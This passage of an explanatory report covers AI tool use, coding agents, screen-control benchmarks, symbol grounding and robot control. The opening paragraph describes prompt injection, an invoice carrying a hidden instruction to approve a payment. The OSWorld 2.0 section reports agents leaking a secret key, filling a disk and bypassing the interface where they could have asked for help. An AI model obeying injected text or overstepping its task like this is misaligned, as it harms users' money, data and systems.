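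This can go wrong at every step. The model might skip the second tool and use an exchange rate it remembers from training. It might ask for March 2025, which is a valid request, so the program would return the wrong invoice without warning. If the database lists the supplier as "Moreira Lda", the search may find nothing, and a model with ReAct's weakness will repeat the request. The invoice could also contain a hidden instruction to approve the payment, and the model might follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

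Early models often got the format of tool requests wrong. On OpenAI's own test of complicated formats, a June 2023 version of GPT-4 followed them less than 40% of the time. In August 2024 OpenAI began blocking any output that broke the required format, and its newest model scored 100%. Blocking guarantees that the program can read the request, though the request may still not make sense.

Mistakes also add up over many calls, as they do in long multiplication, unless the model notices and repairs them.

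### From plugins to coding agents

| Release | Date | What it added | Sign of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugins | March 2023, for a small group; May 2023, for paying users | Outside services inside the chat | OpenAI withdrew them in April 2024 |
| Function calling | June 2023 | Developers' own tools | Hard to count, because it sits inside other products |
| Code execution in ChatGPT | July 2023, for paying users | Python programs run on a user's files | No separate figures at launch |
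| Model Context Protocol | November 2024 | A common way to connect tools | 97 million downloads a month by December 2025 |
| Research agents | December 2024 (Google), February 2025 (OpenAI) | Reports based on many searches | No separate figures at launch |
| Claude Code, a coding agent | February 2025, as a preview; May 2025, generally | Editing files, running programs and fixing errors | $1 billion in annualized revenue by November 2025 |

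Tool use took about 15 months to get from WebGPT to a public product, and another two years to become reliable enough for long programming jobs.

Anthropic's Model Context Protocol made it much easier to connect models to tools, though it didn't make models better at using them. If developers connect ten applications to a hundred tools separately, they need 1,000 connectors. With a shared standard, each application and each tool needs only one, for a total of 110. The download figure comes from Anthropic and overstates human interest, since automated systems download the same software repeatedly.

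Plugins had looked more important than function calling. They let users connect ChatGPT to companies such as Expedia and Instacart, and some commentators compared them to Apple's App Store. According to notes by Raza Habib, who ran the startup Humanloop, Sam Altman told developers within about two months that plugins other than browsing hadn't found a market. Altman thought people wanted ChatGPT inside their apps rather than the reverse. Function calling, released the next month, let developers build such apps.

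Altman's explanation seems right but incomplete. Users had to choose up to three plugins before they started, and booking a flight on Expedia's website was already easy. They also had to check the booking afterward, which used up much of the time the plugin had saved.

Another common explanation is that tools became useful only once models could reason and recover from errors. OpenAI's BrowseComp benchmark, from April 2025, comes fairly close to testing this. Its questions have short answers that are hard to find on the web but easy to check. GPT-4o answered 0.6% of them without a browser and 1.9% with one. The reasoning model o1 answered 9.9% without a browser, and OpenAI's research agent, which could reason and browse, answered 51.5%. Browsing therefore added about one percentage point to GPT-4o's score, but it explains only part of the 42-point gap between o1 and the research agent, because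 the agent used a stronger model than o1 and OpenAI had trained it for this kind of search.

Programming fits the explanation less well. In early 2024, Princeton researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo a scaffold called SWE-agent, with commands for searching, editing and running code. The share of real software bugs it fixed on one benchmark rose from 1.3% to 12.5%. By October 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was fixing 49% of a cleaned-up subset of those bugs. Neither was a reasoning model like o1, but both could read an error message and try something else, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this well enough to be useful.

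Error recovery therefore looks more important than long reasoning itself. It is easier in coding, where a mistake often produces an error message, than in making bookings, where a wrong date still gets confirmed. Programmers can also undo an agent's changes in seconds. Code and test results are text, so the agent doesn't have to operate a screen, and automatic tests readily provide rewards for reinforcement learning. Plugins had almost none of these advantages, and a better model alone might not have saved them. OpenAI brought back a similar product, apps inside ChatGPT, in October 2025, when its models were much stronger. Usage figures for those apps would be a good test of whether a better model is enough.

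Claude Code's revenue started from zero, so any break in an earlier trend would have to appear in total revenue. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the frontier companies' revenue, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Most of this acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. Anthropic was already growing at about that pace in 2024, before Claude Code existed. Coding agents may well have kept it going, since tenfold growth gets harder to sustain every year.

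### How much code AI writes at the laboratories

The companies that build coding agents also use them heavily. *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's new production code by June 2026. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (金融界, 2026).

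Anthropic has tried to measure Claude's contribution to research as well as code. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reports that Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development in August, up from almost none in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at the time. Anthropic now considers a drastic acceleration "imminent", according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

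Outsiders can't easily check this. METR had unusually good access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A 45-fold increase in code doesn't mean research goes 45 times as fast. METR's Thomas Kwa considered the case where other work is a strict bottleneck. If half of engineers' time goes to work that every project needs in the same proportion, such as choosing experiments, faster coding can at most double their output. But a reader of Kwa's analysis noted that the amount of code would then stay below double too, and it has grown 45-fold. So either the extra code partly replaces other work, or much of it isn't worth much. For example, faster coding might let a team test far more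 ideas without finding a larger share of good ones. Not all of Kwa's colleagues accept these modeling assumptions, and controlled trials of developers give more direct evidence about time saved.

Epoch AI tested the part of research that is hardest to reduce to coding. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to discover a training method as good as one that human researchers had described in a new paper, which the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This early result covers only one method, but it shows that models can be much better at writing code than at coming up with good research ideas.

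Google's figures on code resemble Anthropic's, but Google reached a very different conclusion. AI writes over 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The share of code changes in which AI did about three quarters of the work or more rose from 44% in April to 91% in September, though about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) safety report found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI was automating some components, but people remained involved.

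Six weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains and faster releases. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

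Kavukcuoglu may have been describing a change since October, or promoting a product. His remarks and the safety report could also both be right. A laboratory can release models more often without improving them faster, and if each improvement is harder to find than the last, it may need a lot of help from AI just to maintain its old rate of progress.

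## Computer and browser control

Function calling works only where a developer has written a connector. Much office software has no connector, or has one that covers only some of its functions, but people operate almost all of it through a screen. A model that could read the screen and control the mouse and keyboard could in principle use any program.

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, named computer use as a missing ingredient. He complained in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that models "can't use a computer". He expected developers to fix this fairly soon, so that models could join video calls, send emails and run the same apps as people do. He thought a model that also had background knowledge of the job and could work on one problem for weeks would be a "drop-in remote worker".

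Aschenbrenner expected a jump in usefulness more than in intelligence. Businesses get limited value from a chatbot until they rearrange their work around it, which is slow. They already know how to take on a remote employee, so a model that fits that role needs much less rearranging. If it arrives before businesses have finished adapting to weaker models, they will get the benefit of several generations of progress at once, and the jump in economic value "could be somewhat discontinuous". Aschenbrenner thought such a model would probably need a somewhat better base model than GPT-4, but possibly not a much better one. He considered computer use the most straightforward of the three ingredients.

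OpenAI has since used part of this argument to sell a product. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its pitch was that developers would no longer have to build a separate integration for every application, according to *Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026).

### One screenshot, one action

A screen-control agent gets a picture of the screen, chooses an action, and gets a new picture showing the result. Here is a simplified run for the request "add page numbers to this report and save it", with invented coordinates:

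| What the screenshot shows | The model's next action |
|---|---|
| The report, open in a word processor | Click at (310, 42), on the Insert menu |
| The open menu | Click at (330, 415), on "Page Number" |
| A number at the foot of the page | Press Ctrl+S |
| The saved report | Stop and tell the user |

Some agents also read the structure behind the picture, such as a web page's code, which lists each button and its label. This is more exact, but it can differ from what a person would see. In a talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the researcher Mengqi Yuan gave the example of an agent buying two adjacent concert seats. Two free seats look adjacent in the picture, but the page's code shows that they aren't.

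Developers have to teach a model where things are on the screen as well as what to do. Anthropic said in October 2024 that it had trained Claude to count pixels to work out how far to move the cursor. Claude had practiced on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, but it could operate others. OpenAI combined GPT-4o's ability to read images with reinforcement learning. As with code, a program can often check the outcome, for example by opening an exported file, and reward successful attempts. Live websites are hard to practice on because they change, they block automated visitors, and purchases can't be undone.

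Models can now locate items on a screen fairly accurately. On a test of finding items in screenshots of professional software, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.9% and Astra 92.7%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

### From 12% to 86% on short tasks

Most of the record comes from *OSWorld* (2024), a benchmark of 369 tasks on real desktop software and websites. Each task starts on a computer set up in advance, and a script checks the files and settings afterward to see whether the agent succeeded. People completed 72.36% of the tasks, and the best model completed 12.24%. The people were computer science students who were mostly unfamiliar with the programs, so their score doesn't measure expert performance.

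| Date | System | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best model at launch | 12.2% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9% |
| January 2025 | The model behind OpenAI's Operator | 38.1% |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, new run | 86.0% |

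The figure for Sonnet 4.5 comes from gentic.news, and the one for Sonnet 4.6 from GReverse's *How Claude's Computer Use Accuracy Soared from 15% to 72.5%* (2026). GPT-5.4 was the first general-purpose model to pass the human score, according to Future Humanism (2026). In the June results collected by R&D World (2026), three Anthropic models scored within half a point of one another. In August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official table, listed Fable 5 at 86.0% using screen control alone. The best agent of any kind scored 90.2%.

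The scores from September 2025 onward are for a repaired version of the test, and Epoch AI warns that changes to the benchmark make scores from different dates hard to compare. Epoch says a near-perfect score would mean that a model can do simple, realistic jobs in free Linux software, such as exporting a spreadsheet in another format. By its count, about 15% of the tasks need only a command line, and another 30% can be done largely with scripts.

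With that caution, the odds of success rose by about 13% a month from January 2025 to August 2026, without an obvious break. They rose faster between Anthropic's October release and Operator in January, by about 3.5-fold, or roughly ten months of progress at the later rate. Measured from the 22% that Anthropic's model scored when it could take more steps, the rise equals about six months. This looks like a modest jump in level, and it came with OpenAI's reinforcement learning rather than with the first model that could move a cursor.

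### Why longer tasks fail

The median OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by the same laboratory and its collaborators, has 108 tasks with a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a PDF guide, finding the right amount among several on a receipt, matching it to a bank record and recovering an employee number from an old report. A new email can arrive partway through and change the claim.

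In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, finished 20.6% of these tasks, though it had scored 83.5% on the older test. It earned 54.8% of the available partial credit, so it usually got much of the work right. Each attempt cost about $72, or roughly $350 per finished task.

The greater length of the tasks can account for most of that drop. Claude Opus 4.7, taking one action at a time, averaged 318 actions and finished 13.9% of the tasks. If mistakes come at random, that implies it made an uncorrected mistake that caused the task to fail about once every 160 actions. A model with the same error rate would finish 83% of tasks that take 30 actions. Leading models scored 79% to 83% on the older tasks, which are about that long.

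Task length explains only part of the difficulty. Of the tasks a skilled person could do in under half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents, and 44% were hard. In one task, the agent has to book travel while a promotional pop-up drifts around the page. It sees the close button, decides to click it, and clicks where the button used to be. Yuan compares this to a person who closes their eyes to think and opens them only to act. A faster loop of looking and acting helps with this, but more intelligence doesn't help much.

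The agents also rarely went back over their work, and every model spent less than 7% of its effort recovering from mistakes or repairing them. Unlike changes to code, a submitted claim or a sent email usually can't be taken back. One agent uploaded a project containing a secret access key that it should have removed. Another saw that the computer had 398 megabytes of disk space left, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, and filled the disk. In about a third of 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the agent bypassed the visible interface, for instance by pulling data directly out of the browser, instead of working through it or asking for help.

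Scores on these tasks have risen quickly. According to Snorkel AI, Claude Fable 5.1 completed more than 45% of them when it came out at the start of September 2026, over twice the June record. If it needs as many actions as Opus 4.7 did, it makes about one fatal mistake every 400 actions. Partial scores are harder to compare. Snorkel AI puts Fable 5.1 above 60%, while Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* lists it at 77.9%, and OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra on the offline part of the test.

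Harmful side effects seem to be getting rarer too. On OpenAI's own set of computer tasks chosen to provoke bad behavior, the failure rate fell from 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4% for Astra, while Fable 5.1 failed 9.5% of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November, lists better computer use among the release's improvements.

### Three releases that few people used much

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and Stanford trained networks to use a mouse and keyboard on tiny practice web pages. Anthropic offered computer use to developers as a test version in October 2024, four months after Aschenbrenner's essay. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, which controlled a browser, to Americans paying $200 a month. In July 2025, it combined Operator with its research agent and released the result as ChatGPT agent to paying subscribers generally.

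None of these had an effect like ChatGPT's. The Information reported that about four million people a week used ChatGPT agent soon after its launch, but that the number fell below one million within months. No comparable count exists for Operator or Anthropic's tool, so the evidence is thin, but it is consistent with the test scores. A model that fails about six in ten short tasks, as Operator's did, needs supervision, and a user who has to supervise a booking could make it themselves instead. The agents were also much slower than people, which *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found limited their practical use, especially for urgent tasks.

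Speed has improved since. In OpenAI's simulations on *OSWorld 2.0*, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is less than half the median time for a person, but the work is only about 73% right, so a person still has to find the other 27%. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told reporters at Astra's launch that the company had come a long way from "aspirationally training for computer use" (Fortune, 2026), which is a fair description of the previous two years.

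### A test with real freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest thing to a trial of the drop-in worker. The researchers collected 240 projects, mostly by buying past work from freelancers on Upwork. Each project includes the brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. One asks for a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, and another for a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

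Human evaluators compare the AI's files side by side with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish. Evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time.

The index excludes physical work, projects that involve working with other people, and projects whose results take time to appear. So it tests whether AI can do a remote worker's projects, but not whether it can join calls and answer messages, which were a large part of what Aschenbrenner had in mind. But the briefs are complete and require no knowledge of a particular company, so poor onboarding can't explain a low score.

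| Agent | Projects accepted | Number out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in Anthropic's Cowork scaffold | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The last three scores come from *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update by the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that built the index with the company Scale AI. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5's score as 16.1%, because evaluators had judged only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. With 38 successes in 240 projects, chance alone could move the score by nearly five points either way, but the rise since launch is much larger.

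Success doesn't fall on those of these projects that take people longer, unlike on *OSWorld 2.0*. This is probably because a freelancer may spend days drawing by hand what a model can generate with code in minutes, whereas the long office tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* consist of many small steps that depend on one another.

### How much did screen control contribute?

The Center for AI Safety changed several things between the early scores and the latest ones. It ran the new models in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and added a tool for taking screenshots, clicking and typing. A second agent criticized each result as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. Each project could take up to 24 hours and use up to $50 of computing, or $150 for Fable 5. The update doesn't show how much the screen tool contributed, because it includes no run with only that tool removed.

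Screen control wasn't enough by itself. ChatGPT agent had it in October 2025, a year after Anthropic's first release, and got 1.3% of the projects accepted. Several agents that OpenAI hadn't built to operate a screen did better. The three latest models all had the screen tool, and their scores ranged from 6.3% to 15.8%. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 used the same scaffold, but Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects. Its budget was three times as large, mainly because it costs more per word, so the model itself probably explains most of the difference.

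It is harder to tell how much of the rise from 4.2% for Opus 4.6 to 8.3% for Opus 4.8 came from the model and how much from the setup, because both changed at once. The Center for AI Safety says the critic was especially useful, which makes sense because agents rarely check their own work.

Strong agents also avoid the screen when they can. On *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to programs. Opus 4.7 split its effort about equally between those and the screen, and it finished more tasks. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) builds both methods into a scaffold, where one role clicks and types and another runs commands on the same machine. Tests of computer use have also moved in this direction. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), *Agents' Last Exam* has over a thousand tasks from 55 professional fields and allows both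 methods.

Agents still can't do some work well without looking at it. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude, as anyone who opened it in the right program would have noticed. The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge that was supposed to open the files and inspect them as a client would. It accepted nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as the human evaluators did. The Center blames weak computer use in both cases. If that's right, better screen control should still raise the scores, partly by letting agents see what is wrong with their own work.

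On short tasks, the rise began within three months of the first release. Accepted freelance work stayed near zero for at least a year and rose in 2026, when better models, better scaffolds and screen control were all present. Aschenbrenner can fairly say he predicted this, since his remote worker needed all three of his ingredients and he gave developers until 2027. If the odds of acceptance keep growing as they did between the launch of the index and Fable 5's score, AI will complete half of these projects in early 2027. This extrapolation is shaky because part of the growth came from giving the models a better setup, and a lab can add a critic or mouse control only once.

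## Grounding language in perception and action

An agent can operate a screen only if it can read pictures, which language models couldn't do until the early 2020s. Some critics also thought that a machine doesn't understand words at all if they have no connection to anything it can see or touch.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Suppose you know no Chinese and try to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words, so you never reach anything you understand. Harnad argued that a program that handles only symbols is in the same position. Its symbols mean something to the people who read them, but not to the program. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) compares this to the way words in a book mean nothing to the book.

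*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarizes Harnad's proposed solution to the problem. A system would first form sensory images of things, then pick out the features that separate one category from another, and attach names to the categories. It could build the rest of its vocabulary by combining those names. For example, a system that can recognize horses and stripes could learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes". Harnad wanted a neural network to recognize the categories and a symbol system to combine their names, which makes this another neurosymbolic proposal.

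In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models. They imagined two English speakers who live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns which replies tend to follow which messages. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk well, and when the other islander describes her new coconut catapult, praise is a convincing enough reply. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

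Bender and Koller defined meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate with them. They concluded that a system trained only on text can't learn this relation, because text contains only the words.

### Three different claims

People who say AI lacks grounding may mean that a model can't learn meaning from text alone, that training on text alone makes it less capable, or that AGI needs a body. Evidence for one of these claims may not bear on the others.

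No test score can settle the claim about meaning, because even if the octopus had given excellent advice about the bear, Bender and Koller could have replied that it had found better patterns. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that meaning depends on whether a model's internal states have the right causal and historical connection to things in the world. It suggests that training on human feedback might supply this connection and that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient, in which case adding a camera would not test the claim.

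But the bear story also makes a prediction about ability, which was wrong for models trained on enough text. ChatGPT could give sensible advice about bears and sticks in 2022, before it could process images. The comparison is slightly unfair because the octopus had overheard only one pair of islanders, while ChatGPT's training text came from millions of people, many of whom had written about bears, sticks and weapons.

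### Colors and directions learned from text

If text contains this much information about the world, a model trained on it should represent how some physical properties relate to one another. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared text-only models' representations of color words with a map of colors in which distance reflects how different two colors look to people. The two arrangements corresponded significantly, and more closely for warm colors than for cool ones.

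*Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (Patel and Pavlick, 2022) tested whether a model could attach such an arrangement to a world. The researchers drew a small grid in text, with a 1 among zeros, and told the model that the 1 was on the left. They then tested it on related words that weren't in the examples, such as "right". Smaller models did poorly, but the largest version of GPT-3 got several of the new words right. To check that it wasn't just repeating familiar text, they also rotated the whole world, so that every direction word pointed somewhere new but kept its relation to the others. The largest model could still do the task, but it did much worse when they assigned the words at random.

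This is like giving Harnad's student a Chinese dictionary with a few pictures in it. The student may have learned from the definitions alone how thousands of words relate, so a few pictures could be enough to connect many of them to the things they refer to. Patel and Pavlick suggested building grounded models this way instead of from scratch, and developers largely did.

### How a language model reads a picture

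LLaVA, an open model released in April 2023 by researchers in Wisconsin and at Microsoft, is a simple example of the method. It connects a language model to an image encoder, both already trained. OpenAI had trained the encoder, CLIP, on 400 million captioned pictures so that each picture's vector (a list of numbers) was closer to the vector for its own caption than to those for other captions.

The encoder divides a picture 224 pixels wide and high into 256 squares, or patches, and produces a vector z for each patch. A language model already turns every word into a vector before processing it, but of a different length and on a different scale. LLaVA therefore converts each patch vector with a grid of adjustable numbers, W:

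h = W × z

The language model takes in the 256 results alongside the vectors for the user's question and processes both in the same way. The researchers first trained only W, using about 600,000 captioned pictures, until the language model could predict the captions. They then trained W and the language model together on 158,000 questions, conversations and descriptions about pictures.

Many newer models learn from text and images together from the start. They still usually compress each image patch into a vector, which may lose details such as exactly how many mugs are on a table or which one is in front. That could be one reason most of the remaining errors on *Humanity's First Exam* were visual.

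### Did pictures improve reasoning about text?

The ability to read images gave language models new uses. DeepMind's Flamingo, from April 2022, answered about 38% of questions on a test about writing in photographs. In March 2023, OpenAI reported 78% for GPT-4 on the same test. GPT-4 scored 78.5% on questions about charts, against 58.6% for the best earlier system. It scored 88.4% on scanned documents, but a specialized document reader had already reached that score. The gain there was mostly convenience, because one model could now read the document and discuss it.

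Improvements on text tasks are much harder to find. OpenAI published exam scores for GPT-4 with and without vision. Both versions scored 298 out of 400 on the bar exam, and vision raised the law school admission score only from 161 to 163. The gain was larger on the math section of the GRE, a graduate school admission exam, from 157 to 163, but that section includes graphs.

*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) compares six pairs of models, each made up of a text-only model and a version of it that also learned from images. Images ought to help on one of its tests, which checks whether the models' word vectors reflect how things look, sound, feel, taste and smell. Qwen-7B scored 61.3 on this test, and its visual version scored 61.6. BERT scored 72.2, and its visual version scored only 64.2. BERT also scored higher than its visual version on the visual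 questions alone.

*The Curious Case of Visual Grounding* (Sauter, Zuidema and de Heer Kloots, 2025) found that training with pictures helped a text model separate words by meaning in its internal representations, but didn't do this for a speech model. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) reviews experiments in which pictures modestly improved scores on text-only tests, including one that used images generated from the text. Those images could add knowledge from outside the text because the image generator had learned from real pictures.

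These gains came mostly from small models and simple tasks. In *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026), training two image-reading models to rely more on the images hardly changed their scores on math and general knowledge. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) argues for using generated images to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but notes at the outset that nobody had yet shown that grounding makes reasoning more robust. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) suggests that pictures help so little partly because models with vision often fail to use their visual representations when they work on text.

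Training on text alone makes a model less capable at tasks that involve pictures, but there is little evidence that it makes a model worse at reasoning in words. A large enough body of text may already contain most of what pictures would teach about verbal problems.

### From pictures to robot movements

In April 2022, Google's SayCan used a language model to break a request into steps. When asked to clean up a spill, it could work out that the robot should first fetch a rag. But other software had to make the robot fetch it, which turned out to be harder, according to Williams (2026) in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

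Google's RT-2, from July 2023, was the first vision-language-action model. It was made by taking a model that could already read images and training it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. It receives a camera image and an instruction, and outputs a short series of numbers instead of a sentence. The numbers specify how far to move the gripper in three directions, how far to rotate it around three axes, and how far to open it. Each number has 256 possible values, so a gripper that can move up to five centimeters either way would move in steps of about 0.4 millimeters.

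Because RT-2 kept what it had learned from the web, it could move a banana to a particular number on a table without practicing that task. In unfamiliar situations it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for RT-1, which had trained on robot data without this background knowledge. Lee (2026) calls RT-2 the "GPT-3 moment" for robotics in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. The comparison also suggests that robots still had far to go, since GPT-3 came out two and a half years before ChatGPT.

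The largest RT-2 model could issue only one to three commands a second. In 2024 Physical Intelligence addressed this in its model π0 by adding a smaller network that plans a sequence of movements at once. Google's latest model, Gemini Robotics 2, controls a robot's whole body. As of August 2026, only selected partners had access to it, and it controlled multi-fingered hands much less well than simple grippers, according to *Gemini Robotics Released One Policy From Feet to Fingertips*.

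| Ability | First demonstration | Reliable performance | General release | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about images | April 2022 | 2024 for documents; not yet for counting and positions | September 2023, for paying ChatGPT users | 38% on writing in photographs | 78% |
| Turning instructions into robot movements | July 2023 | Only for narrow tasks | February 2025, as free weights for researchers | 32% in unfamiliar situations | 62% |
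| Controlling a robot arm with a general-purpose model | 2024, with separate software to find objects | Not yet | September 2026 | 0.9% of simulated tasks | 22.5% |

### An unexpected robot controller

The last row of the table covers GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released as a general-purpose model and people then connected to robot arms. In July 2026, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) had found that general models directing an arm themselves completed between 0% and 5.5% of simulated kitchen tasks.

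The fullest comparison uses a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a pair of arms, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, published in July. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, gave Astra three camera views and let it choose where each gripper should go next. Ordinary software worked out how to bend the joints. These are the percentages of attempts that succeeded:

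| Controller | Overall | Unfamiliar scenes | Precision | Long tasks | Memory | Open-ended instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert people, by remote control | 76.0 | 87.8 | 64.0 | 74.3 | 74.3 | 79.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 22.5 | 30.5 | 4.0 | 8.3 | 38.7 | 31.0 |
| DM0.5, the best robot model | 19.3 | 11.0 | 16.8 | 19.5 | 47.4 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

This was a huge jump for general-purpose models but a small one for robot control as a whole. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 8.8% on July 3 to 19.3% on September 10, and at that rate Astra's lead equaled about three weeks of progress. Even this comparison favors Astra, which was given a written description of each task and its scoring stages that the robot models didn't have. However, some of the summer's rise may have come from companies submitting models they had already built.

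Astra and the robot models are good at different things. Astra aligned a set of blocks correctly in half its attempts, while no robot model ever did, but it built a tower of blocks only 2% of the time, compared with 79% for the best robot model. On a real arm, Astra put a block in a bowl 19 times out of 20 but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot only twice in 20 tries, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). The same article describes a robot copying a new task after Astra saw one video of a person doing it, but when Zhang and colleagues gave Astra one demonstration in each of 340 matched trials, its overall success rate fell.

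量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time on 16 real two-arm tasks, each repeated 30 times, and that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time two months later. The success rate for picking up bread with tongs rose from 10% to 90%. GPT-6.2 Astra also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

Speed is a bigger obstacle than these scores suggest. GPT-6.2 Astra still takes about ten seconds to decide on each short burst of movement, which is far too slow for a robot that has to keep its balance. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), 30 seconds of simulated walking took 250 calls to Astra, averaging 40 seconds each. The simulation was paused during every call, for a total of almost three hours. One compromise is to have Astra plan and a fast robot model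 control the movement. *VICTR* (2026) supports this division, since its pilot study found Astra already capable at planning but behind robot-specific models in physical execution.

### Which robots do paid work

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, rated robots on 14 practical tasks in February. Robots were in full commercial use for two of the tasks, picking varied items in warehouses and inspecting things underwater, and in limited use for another two, delivering food and carrying people around large buildings. For the other ten, including folding laundry, cleaning a kitchen and assembling furniture, they were still in the laboratory.

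Robots in commercial use mostly rely on single-purpose systems, so vision-language-action models have done little to create this business. Laundry is a partial exception. DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% met the required quality, but towels are all much alike. Rivière and Denain consider the main bottleneck to be transfer, meaning the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without much retraining.

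Even comparisons between robot models don't carry over well from one benchmark to another. The Allen Institute for AI reported that its model MolmoAct 2 succeeded at 20.6% of household tasks on the institute's own benchmark, compared with 10.3% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5. On Chen and colleagues' simulated tasks, π0.5 succeeded 6.9% of the time and MolmoAct 2 0.4%. In their tests on real robots, π0.5 had the highest success rate of the ten models, at 12.8%.

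### Does AGI need a body?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued in 1990 that an intelligent system needs representations grounded in the physical world. He thought researchers should start with simple robots that sense and act, and work up from there.

If AGI means the ability to do people's intellectual work, the evidence is against the claim that it needs a body. Models without bodies write most of the code at the leading laboratories and have proved the Riemann hypothesis. If AGI must also cook and repair plumbing, it needs some kind of body by definition, and the claim is uninformative about how intelligence develops.

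Astra is some evidence that skills can transfer from computer work to robots, the opposite of the direction Brooks expected. Williams explains that people tried it on robots because it had become so good at building 3D models on a computer. However, outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI had also trained it on robot data.

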